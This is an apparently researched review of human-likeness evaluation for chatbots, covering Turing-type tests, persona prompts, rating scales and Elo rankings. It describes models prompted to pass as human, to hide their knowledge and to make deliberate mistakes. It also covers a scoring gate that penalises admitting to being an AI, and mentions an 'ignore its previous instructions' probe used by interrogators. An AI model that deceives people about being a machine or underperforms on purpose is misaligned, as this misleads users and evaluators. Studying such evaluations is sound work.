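# Human-likeness as an evaluation target for conversational models: how it is scored and how it can diverge from task quality

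## What is measured when a chatbot is scored for human-likeness

A chatbot's human-likeness is the degree to which a judge, either a human reader or a scoring program, finds that its replies or conversations resemble what a person would produce. The term describes text or speech and implies nothing about consciousness. It is also distinct from human-level ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives the example of a machine that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods entirely unlike human thinking, which makes it human-level but not human-like. Conversely, a machine that makes errors the way people do counts as human-like even if its accuracy is lower. Task quality, a third property, is how well a reply or conversation serves its purpose, such as by being correct, following instructions or resolving a request.

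Suppose a user writes that her train leaves at 2:10 pm, the station is 35 minutes away and she wants to be there 20 minutes early, and she asks when to leave home. One chatbot replies, "ugh I hate cutting it close too, leave at 1:30 and you'll be totally fine." Another replies, "To arrive 20 minutes before a 2:10 pm departure, allowing 35 minutes for travel, you should leave at 1:15 pm." Most readers would probably say the first reply seems more human, but it is wrong, since she would reach the station at 2:05 with five minutes to spare. The second reply is stiff but correct. A study that scored replies on how human they seem would rank these two chatbots in the opposite order from a study that scored whether they answer the question.

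### Four meanings of human-likeness

Researchers use "human-likeness" to mean different things. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, call "humanlikeness" and "anthropomorphism" suitcase words, because people pack several meanings into each. They use "humanlikeness" for design choices that imitate human traits and "anthropomorphism" for users' attribution of human qualities to a machine. Anthropomorphism can occur without humanlike design, as when people see a happy or sad face in a car's headlights. Studies that score chatbots for human-likeness use the term in at least four ways.

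The oldest measure of human-likeness is whether a judge mistakes the chatbot for a person. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players and has to say which one is the computer. In Turing-type tests, a judge still has to decide whether a conversation partner is a human or a machine. The correctness of the chatbot's answers matters only as far as it affects that verdict. A correct answer could even hurt the chatbot's score if the judge thinks only a machine would phrase it that way.

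When raters judge how similar a chatbot is to a person, they mark how human its text seems on a scale, and they may know that a machine wrote it. Many studies borrow the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales designed for robots. A chatbot can score well on such a scale without fooling anyone, because a reader who knows the source of a reply can still find it warm and natural.

A third meaning of human-likeness doesn't depend on anyone's impression. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) define it as matching the statistics of human text. They count 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in human texts of one kind, such as news reports or transcribed conversations, and in texts that a model wrote for similar situations. Then they compute the distance between the two collections. As a baseline, they repeatedly draw two separate samples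 of the human texts and measure the distance between those. If the model's texts are farther from the human texts than the human samples usually are from each other, the model writes unlike people in that kind of text. The method compares whole collections and needs texts of about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't score one-line answers about a train. *HumT DumT* (2025) introduces a measure that works on a single text. It compares the probability a language model assigns to "He said" or "She said" as a lead-in to the text with the probability it assigns to "It said".

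The fourth meaning is a count of human-like behaviours. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have inner states, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation. The casual reply about the train contains one, since "I hate cutting it close" claims a feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues regard saying "I" as relatively innocuous but link claims of inner states to over-reliance by users, so a high count does not mean a model is better.

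These meanings overlap only partly, and the same study gives some idea of how much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. One version was instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On the five-point Godspeed scale, the first averaged 4 and the second 3.25. So the behaviours raise the ratings, at least when a prompt pushes them to extremes. But the version with few of them still scored above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people also respond to other things, perhaps to fluent conversation itself.

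### Task quality, qualification rate and task success rate

Some studies score human-likeness and task quality together. Raters for *ComperDial* (2024), a collection of scored dialogue replies, gave each reply a single mark from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Their instructions listed "humanness" as one of six features of high quality and described the top mark as the feeling of talking to an actual human. Readers can't tell from such a mark whether a reply lost points for being wrong or for being stiff.

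A qualification rate is the share of replies or conversations that meet every minimum requirement on a list written by the researchers. It is also called a pass rate or an acceptance rate, and some tables label it "ACC", for accuracy. The rate can only be interpreted alongside the list, because the list determines which replies pass. For the train question, the stiff reply passes and the casual one fails if the list requires a correct time and a polite tone, but the results are reversed if it requires everyday wording and no trace of a customer-service voice.

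*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese private messaging between invented characters. It defines human-like dialogue as "behavioral rather than ontological", meaning that the term describes what the text does and doesn't imply that the system has emotions or a human identity. Before quality is scored, a validity gate rejects any conversation with a serious fault, such as copying an earlier message word for word, claiming to have sent a photo in a text-only chat, or mentioning that one is an AI. The remaining conversations are 
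scored with checkboxes for each message and for the conversation as a whole, and a strict pass requires all of them. The criteria include colloquial style, no assistant tone, and no more expertise than suits the character. They don't include whether an answer is correct. The pass rate therefore measures human-likeness, although a reader who sees "ACC" in a table could easily mistake it for task quality.

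Even with a fixed list of checks, the pass rate depends on the threshold the researchers choose. *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, turns the checks into a score between 0 and 1 and reports pass rates at three thresholds. On the same everyday chats, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes 94% of the time at 0.85, 88% at 0.90 and 52% at 0.95.

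The score also depends on the denominator. Song and colleagues compute their strict rate only over conversations that passed the gate and track the rejected ones separately, while Liu and colleagues count a rejected conversation as a failure. If the gate rejects 40 of 100 conversations and 30 meet every requirement, the qualification rate is 50% by the first method and 30% by the second.

Task success rate is the share of conversations in which the goal was reached, as judged by a rule or the outcome rather than by anyone's impression. Such figures often come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark. In its telecom part, a customer's phone has a fault such as lost mobile data. The chatbot can look things up and change settings on the company's side, but it must talk the customer through the steps on the phone. When the conversation ends, a program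 checks the state of the simulated phone and account, for example whether the service status now reads "connected". *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines the rate as the fraction of test episodes whose final state fully satisfies the user's stated request.

The telecom tasks are scored only by inspecting the final state, so whether a chatbot passes depends on whether it restores the phone's connection, not on how curt or charming it is. Barres and colleagues also allow conditions written in ordinary language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause. Someone or something has to read the conversation to check those conditions, so scoring with them does not completely separate the outcome from the impression the chatbot makes.

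### Models, training and judges

Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set during training) and run it themselves. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that the training data is unknown for many open-weight models, as it is for proprietary ones, so a model may have already seen the material a study uses to test it.

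Language models first learn to predict text, including a great deal that people wrote to each other. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Much of the typical chatbot manner comes from this stage, and developers can change it there.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies. Song and colleagues used 16,436 examples, each recording what a character wrote, how long the character waited before sending it, and whether the character stayed silent instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of imitating examples. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The reward can be a human-likeness score, as in *HAL* (2026), a method for training models to seem more human.

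Preference optimisation is post-training on pairs of replies in which someone has marked one as better. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly on these pairs, without first training a separate reward model. The wording of the question given to annotators is therefore important. If they mark whichever of the two train replies sounds more like a friend, the model learns to write "leave at 1:30".

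Developers can also change a model's manner without any training by giving it a persona prompt, which tells it to act as a particular kind of person. Song and colleagues' character cards give an age, an occupation, habits of expression and topics the character knows little about. The same model can seem much more human with a good card than without one, so a human-likeness score applies to the model and its prompt together.

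Many of the scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of other models. It can score thousands of conversations against a long checklist, which would take human raters weeks. Each study has to check whether the judge's scores match those people would give. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), human raters and LLM judges ranked six companion models, and their rankings correlated at 0.545, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, that figure is rough. Liu and colleagues found closer agreement on everyday chat, with a correlation of at least 0.80 (on a different and usually stricter scale) between every pair of judges, including human raters.

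### Why developers want human-likeness and why others distrust it

For some products, sounding like a person is a large part of what users want. Liu and colleagues give the examples of game characters and companions that ease loneliness, where users want a convincing social partner and not only fluent answers. Role-play is similar, since a bulleted summary would be out of character for a medieval innkeeper. In voice agents, pauses and turn-taking matter as well as words. Díaz and colleagues write that developers add such features in the belief that users prefer systems that mirror human communication. The paper also reports that the effects are mixed and that too much human-likeness can distract people or make them feel less in control.

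Researchers also want human-likeness in user simulators, which are models that play the human user so that another system can be tested or trained. Researchers can learn little about real users from a test with unrealistic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used a simulator to hold thousands of conversations with chatbots, and asked crowdworkers to rate both sides of 290 of them. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots.

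Distrust of human-likeness as a goal is older than language models. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranging the sentence around it. For example, it could turn "I am sad" into "How long have you been sad?" Its main script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption came from the speaker. The tendency to read understanding into such a program is now called the ELIZA effect.

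Modern chatbots can do far more than ELIZA, but a human manner is still poor evidence that an answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may overestimate what a system can do, share private information with it or come under its influence. In focus groups that Díaz and colleagues held with 30 technology workers in late 2023, an engineer recalled a chatbot supplying a Linux command that would have been dangerous to run. The engineer cared much more about accuracy than about the human-like aspect, which they called "misleading". Today's models make fewer such mistakes than those of 2023, but the problem remains because people who have come to trust a system have less reason to check it.

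The other objection is deception. Song and colleagues write that a deployed system should disclose that it is an AI, yet their gate voids any conversation in which the model does so. The two positions are compatible if the disclosure appears outside the conversation, such as in an on-screen label. But training a model to pass that gate would still make it less likely to give a straight answer when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person.

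## Tests in which a judge must tell the human from the machine

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and might, for example, say that his hair is nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

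Later in the same paper, Turing changed the test so that a man plays the woman's part, and scholars still argue about which version he meant. Most researchers now use the version in which one person and one machine both claim to be human.

Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. But the game rewards resemblance to a person, and Turing assumed that a machine would do best by giving the answers a man would naturally give. He conceded that a machine might lose because it thought in a way very unlike a person, but replied only that this need not worry anyone if a machine could play well.

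In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains why a machine might make one. Critics had argued that an interrogator could unmask a machine with arithmetic problems because it would never get them wrong. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes". So even in the paper that started these tests, a machine has to give worse answers to seem more human.

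Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Some later writers turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion of the game.

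### Contests and the persona that excuses errors

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest, held from 1990 to 2020, in which programs tried to fool a panel of judges. Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that no program was ever declared to have passed.

In 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human. The organisers declared that it had passed the Turing test because it had cleared the 30% mark. The program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English as a second language. Judges could attribute most of its faults, such as odd sentences, gaps in knowledge and frequent changes of subject, to the boy's age and background, though the same faults would have made them suspicious of an adult. The result therefore owed a lot to the choice of character,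 and a third is well below the half expected if the judges had flipped coins.

### Chance level and the human baseline

Modern experiments use two forms of the game. In the two-party form, each judge talks to one hidden partner, called the witness, and says whether it is a human or a machine. A system's score, called its pass rate, is the share of its conversations in which the judge says it is human. In the three-party form, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. The system's score is its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine.

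Judges who flipped coins would produce a score of 50% in either the two-party or the three-party form. Real judges may also lean towards one verdict, which affects only the two-party form. Suppose that judges can't tell people from machines and say "human" 80% of the time. In a two-party test, the machine and real people would both score 80%. A two-party score therefore needs a human baseline, which is how often judges recognise real people as people. In a three-party test, the same judges have to choose between two witnesses, so the machine would score 50%. That form has no separate human baseline, because the person wins every game that the machine loses.

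The three-party form is usually harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, explain that the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people write. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

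A score of 50% can also mean that the judges weren't paying attention, so Jones and Bergen include ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, in their experiments. If judges reliably reject ELIZA but can't pick out a newer system, carelessness alone doesn't explain the newer system's score.

### GPT-4 in the two-party test

For their two-party test, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Some served as human witnesses, and the rest were interrogators, who each had one five-minute typed conversation with a person, ELIZA, or one of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and the real people 67%.

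Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether the standard is chance or the human baseline. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because 54% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, while the interrogators could clearly spot ELIZA. But GPT-4 scored significantly lower than the human participants, so the interrogators' verdicts must have contained some information about who was who.

A persona prompt told both GPT models to play a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. It also told them not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. This persona mostly hid the models' abilities, unlike Goostman's, which had excused the program's limitations. The software also delayed their messages, since an instant reply would have revealed that they were machines.

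The interrogators most often explained their verdicts by style (spelling, grammar, capital letters and tone), which made up 43% of the reasons. Personality and humour made up 24%, and knowledge or reasoning only 10%. When interrogators asked about logic and maths, they judged correctly 78% of the time, but only 13% of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning of any kind. This doesn't prove that such questions help, since the people who thought to ask them may have been better judges anyway.

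### Newer models in the three-party test

The three-party experiments appeared in 2025 and in a journal, with an added replication, in May 2026. Jones and Bergen used two groups, 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations on a split screen. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

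Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions given to human players. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, received only the basic prompt. The table gives the win rates.

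| System | Prompt | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human in nearly three out of four games. It did significantly better than chance with both students and Prolific workers, while LLaMa beat chance only with the Prolific workers. The students were better judges overall, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat lunch.

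GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, even though it could write essays, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and ELIZA could do none of this. Even GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. People do expect a chatbot to give helpful, well-written replies, so a far more capable system can gain nothing in this test because its strengths make it recognizable as a machine.

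The prompt made much more difference. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, found an even larger effect when 50 students read transcripts of two-party tests. The students judged GPT-4o human 30% of the time with a minimal prompt, 64% with a sarcastic persona and 84% with a persona that wrote informally and made spelling mistakes. In the two-party test of 2024, by contrast, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same persona and scored within four points of each other. GPT-4o's 21% in the three-party test is therefore weak evidence of that model's limits, because its prompt didn't tell it how to behave.

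Jones and Bergen answer the objection that a model that needs a script hasn't really passed by pointing out that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could instead train the same behaviour into a model. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a win rate above 50%, since the model has to seem more human than the people it plays against. That seems right, but the contest was uneven because only the model had instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they had been given the same instructions.

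In UC San Diego's announcement of the results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than displaying knowledge. The interrogators' reasons support this. They cited linguistic style most often (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Some of their most accurate verdicts came from judging a witness human because it didn't know something any AI should know, so a model that answered every question well would have hurt its chances. Interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions also tended to judge accurately, though few tried either.

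### Replications with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games with 205 Prolific workers, GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators were slightly worse than chance at telling the person from GPT-5, even with nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter test. It isn't clear why GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, because both the model and the time limit changed. The extra time may be part of the reason, since LLaMa's win rate among Prolific workers also fell, from 65% to 56%.

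Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2. They expected the model to fail because Finnish is scarcer than English in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

Segersven and Henttonen gave GPT-5.2 the description of the experiment that human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They added one rule, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Bergen had concluded from earlier tests that models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. GPT-5.2 apparently could work it out, although the length rule removed one clue that might have exposed it.

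Thirty-six games can't establish that the judges had no ability, since the results are also compatible with judges who were right noticeably more often than wrong. The study is more informative about their mistakes. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and when they relied on language, their identifications were wrong significantly more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, however, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, so advice on what to ask may not apply to other models or languages.

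### Judges who take people for machines

The human baseline in a two-party test is usually far below 100%. At the first Loebner contest in 1991, some judges thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a program, because they believed no person would know so much. Researchers call this mistake the confederate effect, after the "confederates", the hidden people who take part alongside the programs.

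Judges in recent tests also often mistake people for machines. In the two-party test of 2024, interrogators did so with a third of the people. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, the students who held the conversations misjudged 29% of the people, and those who only read the transcripts misjudged 27%. One reader took a person for a machine after finding the replies "too robotic" and reading that the person had brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends.

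Jones and Bergen suggest that judges mistake humans for machines more often as AI improves. When chatbots were poor, a fluent reply had to come from a person, but a judge who knows that machines can be fluent has less reason to conclude that a fluent reply is human. If so, the human baseline will change with public expectations, and a two-party score from 2024 isn't directly comparable with one from 2026, even if the procedure is the same.

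The confederate effect also helps explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. GPT-4o's informal persona fitted their idea of human writing so well that readers judged it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. A high score therefore means a system matches what judges expect of a person, which may differ from how people behave.

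### Longer conversations

In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) tried to test long conversations without asking people to chat with a stranger for hours, which few will do in an experiment. They gave a model a real person's chat history and told it to continue in the same style. For the long condition, the model first wrote 100 turns of an imaginary conversation between that person and someone else, then had 10 real turns with a human. Then 236 judges compared the result with a conversation between two people on the same topic and tried to identify which one involved a machine.

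| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

The table gives the share of comparisons in which judges failed to identify the machine. All three models did much worse in longer conversations. But judges in the long condition assessed only the last 10 turns, so the drop from 10 to 110 turns doesn't come from them having more evidence. The models' style seems to have drifted after they read 100 turns of their own writing. For example, their messages grew longer, and in one setting Claude's averaged 17 words more than those of the person it was imitating. In a real conversation, half the text would come from someone else, which might keep a model's style closer to that of the person it is imitating.

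The format also mattered. Judges failed to spot Claude in 40% of the 10-turn comparisons when both sides could send several short messages in a row, but in only 19% when they had to take strict turns. These models were from 2024. The 15-minute replication with GPT-5 found no sign that judges did better in games with more messages, but its conversations had a median of only 22 messages, so it doesn't show how well judges could identify a current model over hundreds.

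### Judges who know the person

Judges who know a person can assess whether a reply sounds like that person, not just whether it sounds human. Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* with a method called ECHO. Ten people filled in a questionnaire about their background, tastes and ways of speaking, and the researchers gave the answers to several systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each person and the systems then answered the same questions in writing. At least seven acquaintances of each person saw the answers in pairs and picked the one they thought their friend had written.

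The acquaintances who served as judges picked the machine's answer 42.8% of the time overall and about 48% of the time for the best system, a custom version of ChatGPT. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, which is surprising for such old models. But Ng and colleagues had corrected the spelling, capitalization and spacing in all the answers so that judges would attend to the content, which removed the clues that judges in other tests rely on most. The judges also couldn't ask their own questions, because they only saw answers to questions chosen in advance.

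In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats live for up to ten minutes with a friend and with someone pretending to be that friend. With 30 human participants, judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than chance. The researchers then built an impostor from Gemini 1.5 Pro and ten years of the lead author's private messages. The lead author's friends and colleagues picked this system as the real person over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the lead author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

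These numbers are too small to show that a machine can replace someone among friends. The human result is perhaps more useful, because it shows how little evidence the players had. They had to discuss set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade the kind of personal questions a suspicious friend would ask first. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from the person. Current methods failed with these judges but did far better with strangers. Familiarity therefore helps people detect a machine, at least when the test lets them use what they know about the person.

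### Speech

Spoken conversation gives a judge more evidence than text does. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most conversations lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. Online volunteers listened to these recordings, mixed with conversations between two people, and said whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The 397 listeners made 2,968 judgements. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

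The researchers had made the task easier for the machines by telling some systems to play a human role and throwing out recordings in which a system said it was a machine. They also evened out pauses and volume, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems couldn't imitate. The systems still clearly failed. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, whereas knowledge of language models hadn't helped judges in the text tests.

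To find out what gave the systems away, Li and colleagues had people rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on 18 dimensions of human-likeness. The dimensions fall into five groups:

- habits of meaning and language use
- features of delivery such as rhythm, intonation and stress
- physiological features of the voice
- signs of a mechanical persona
- expression of emotion

The systems came close to human scores on logical coherence, remembering what had been said, and pronunciation. They lost points for regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, flat emotion and an assistant-like manner. So systems that hardly anyone took for a person were nearly at human level on the qualities most relevant to giving a useful answer. Synthetic voices reading prepared scripts fooled listeners more often than most of the systems did, so voice quality can't be the only problem.

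### Language models as judges

Several of these studies also used language models as judges. Li and colleagues found that nine existing AI models could not reliably tell human speech from machine speech. They got good results only after they trained a judge to score the 18 dimensions and fed its scores to a simple classifier.

Language models were less accurate than people at judging text conversations in two studies. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts that their students read, and it was right 49% of the time, compared with 60% for human readers. GPT-4o called 81% of all witnesses human, including 95% of those that were GPT-4o with the informal persona. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in their longest conversations, where human judges failed to identify GPT-4 as the machine in 13% of comparisons and GPT-4 as a judge failed in 36%.

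In ECHO, Ng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two answers a person had written, and it chose the machine's answer 91% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong about half the time, so GPT-4 must have detected a difference between the answers but mislabeled it. Ng and colleagues suspect that GPT models prefer text from models like themselves. A developer who used such a judge to make a chatbot more humanlike would tend to choose changes that made it less humanlike.

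All of these judges were older models, and newer ones may do better. But a model that judges transcripts from Turing-type tests well might not do as well in ordinary use. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models as judges, cautions that the interrogators in its transcripts often asked questions designed to expose a machine. Those conversations may therefore contain more clues than conversations in which nobody suspects a machine.

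## Ratings and side-by-side choices of chatbot replies

People can also judge how human a chatbot seems without having to decide whether it is a person or a machine. Researchers either ask raters to score a chatbot on a scale or show them two chatbots and ask which one seems more human.

### Rating scales

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*, proposed the Godspeed questionnaire as a set of five short questionnaires. The one for anthropomorphism has five pairs of opposites, and the respondent gives the robot a mark from 1 to 5 between the two ends of each pair:

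- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

Researchers then average the marks. This format may distort answers less than asking people whether they agree with a statement, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. But researchers who use it are assuming that words like "natural" and "lifelike" mean the same thing to everyone.

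In the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report, people who gave a robot a high mark on one pair tended to do so on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was between 0.86 and 0.93, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. But the answers would be just as consistent if the items all measured how much people liked the robot, so consistency doesn't prove that the items measure human-likeness. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), a university's review of the questionnaire, rates its development at only 23%. Among other gaps, the reviewers found no reported test of validity and no analysis of whether the items belong together.

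Ibrahim and colleagues left out the pair about movement because a text chatbot has no body. Across the remaining four pairs, the two versions of Gemini averaged 4 and 3.25. On machine-like/human-like, the most direct of the four, the version told to show few human-like behaviours scored 3.01, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Its overall average of 3.25 was higher mainly because it scored 3.71 on fake/natural, so people can apparently find a chatbot's text natural without finding it human-like. The overall score also includes unconscious/conscious, so it partly measures whether people think the chatbot has a mind, which is separate from whether it writes like a person.

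Other researchers have changed the questionnaire more. *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge* replaces the movement pair with adaptive/rigid and uses a seven-point scale on which higher scores mean more machine-like. A 5 is the top score for human-likeness on the original scale, but on this one it describes a somewhat mechanical chatbot. *Why should I use social chatbots?* uses four pairs in German, one of them about whether the chatbot has a will of its own.

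Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when the studies use identical items, because some raters are more generous than others and the first chatbot a rater sees affects how they score the next ones.

### Side-by-side choices

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tried to avoid these problems by asking raters to choose between two chatbots instead of scoring each one. A rater sees two whole conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot, with the chatbots' messages highlighted. The question for humanness is "Which speaker sounds more human?" and the question for engagingness is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

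Li and colleagues chose these questions by testing 13 wordings for four qualities, with about 20 answers per wording. For every wording, raters compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak, repetitive chatbot, so there was a clear right answer. The engagingness question produced 87.5% agreement. Even the best wording for humanness produced only 76.9%, the lowest of the four qualities, which means nearly a quarter of the raters went against the majority on a comparison meant to be easy.

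Agreement fell to 71.4% when raters were told to guess which speaker was human and which was a bot. With 20 answers, that is a difference of about one person's answer, so it doesn't show that the Turing-type wording is worse. Some other differences were too large to dismiss this way. Agreement was 86.7% when raters were asked which speaker was more interesting and reminded that one of them had to be the boring one, but only 69.6% when they were asked which was more boring.

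Side-by-side choices can reveal differences that ratings miss. Two of the chatbots had humanness ratings only 0.01 apart in an earlier study, yet raters who compared their conversations directly chose one of them 64% of the time. The method also makes careless raters easier to catch. Each rater first compared a person with a weak chatbot, and Li and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot.

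To save money, the researchers also had each chatbot talk to itself. Raters ranked the chatbots on engagingness almost as they had before, except that a model from the company Hugging Face fell to last place. It had done reasonably well with people, but its conversations with itself soon broke down.

### From choices to a ranking

A win rate is enough to compare two chatbots. For a larger group, researchers often convert the choices into Elo ratings, a system designed for chess players. The difference between two chatbots' ratings gives the expected score of chatbot A against chatbot B, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

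$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

R_A and R_B are the ratings, and E_A is the probability that a rater picks A, if there are no ties. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. After each comparison, a program updates A's rating:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

S_A is 1 if the rater picks A, 0 if the rater picks B and 0.5 for a tie. K determines how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

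Suppose A has 1,100 points, B has 1,000 and K is 32, the value used in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. If the rater picks B, A loses 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points, which leaves A with 1,079.5 and B with 1,020.5. If the rater picks A, A gains 11.5 points. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of speech systems, uses a K of 4, so a win for B would move each rating by 2.6 points.

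The order of the comparisons matters because each update starts from the current ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32 and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win moves each rating by about 17.5 points, and B finishes about three points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead by the same margin. Giving recent results more weight in this way makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for a chatbot that stays the same throughout the experiment.

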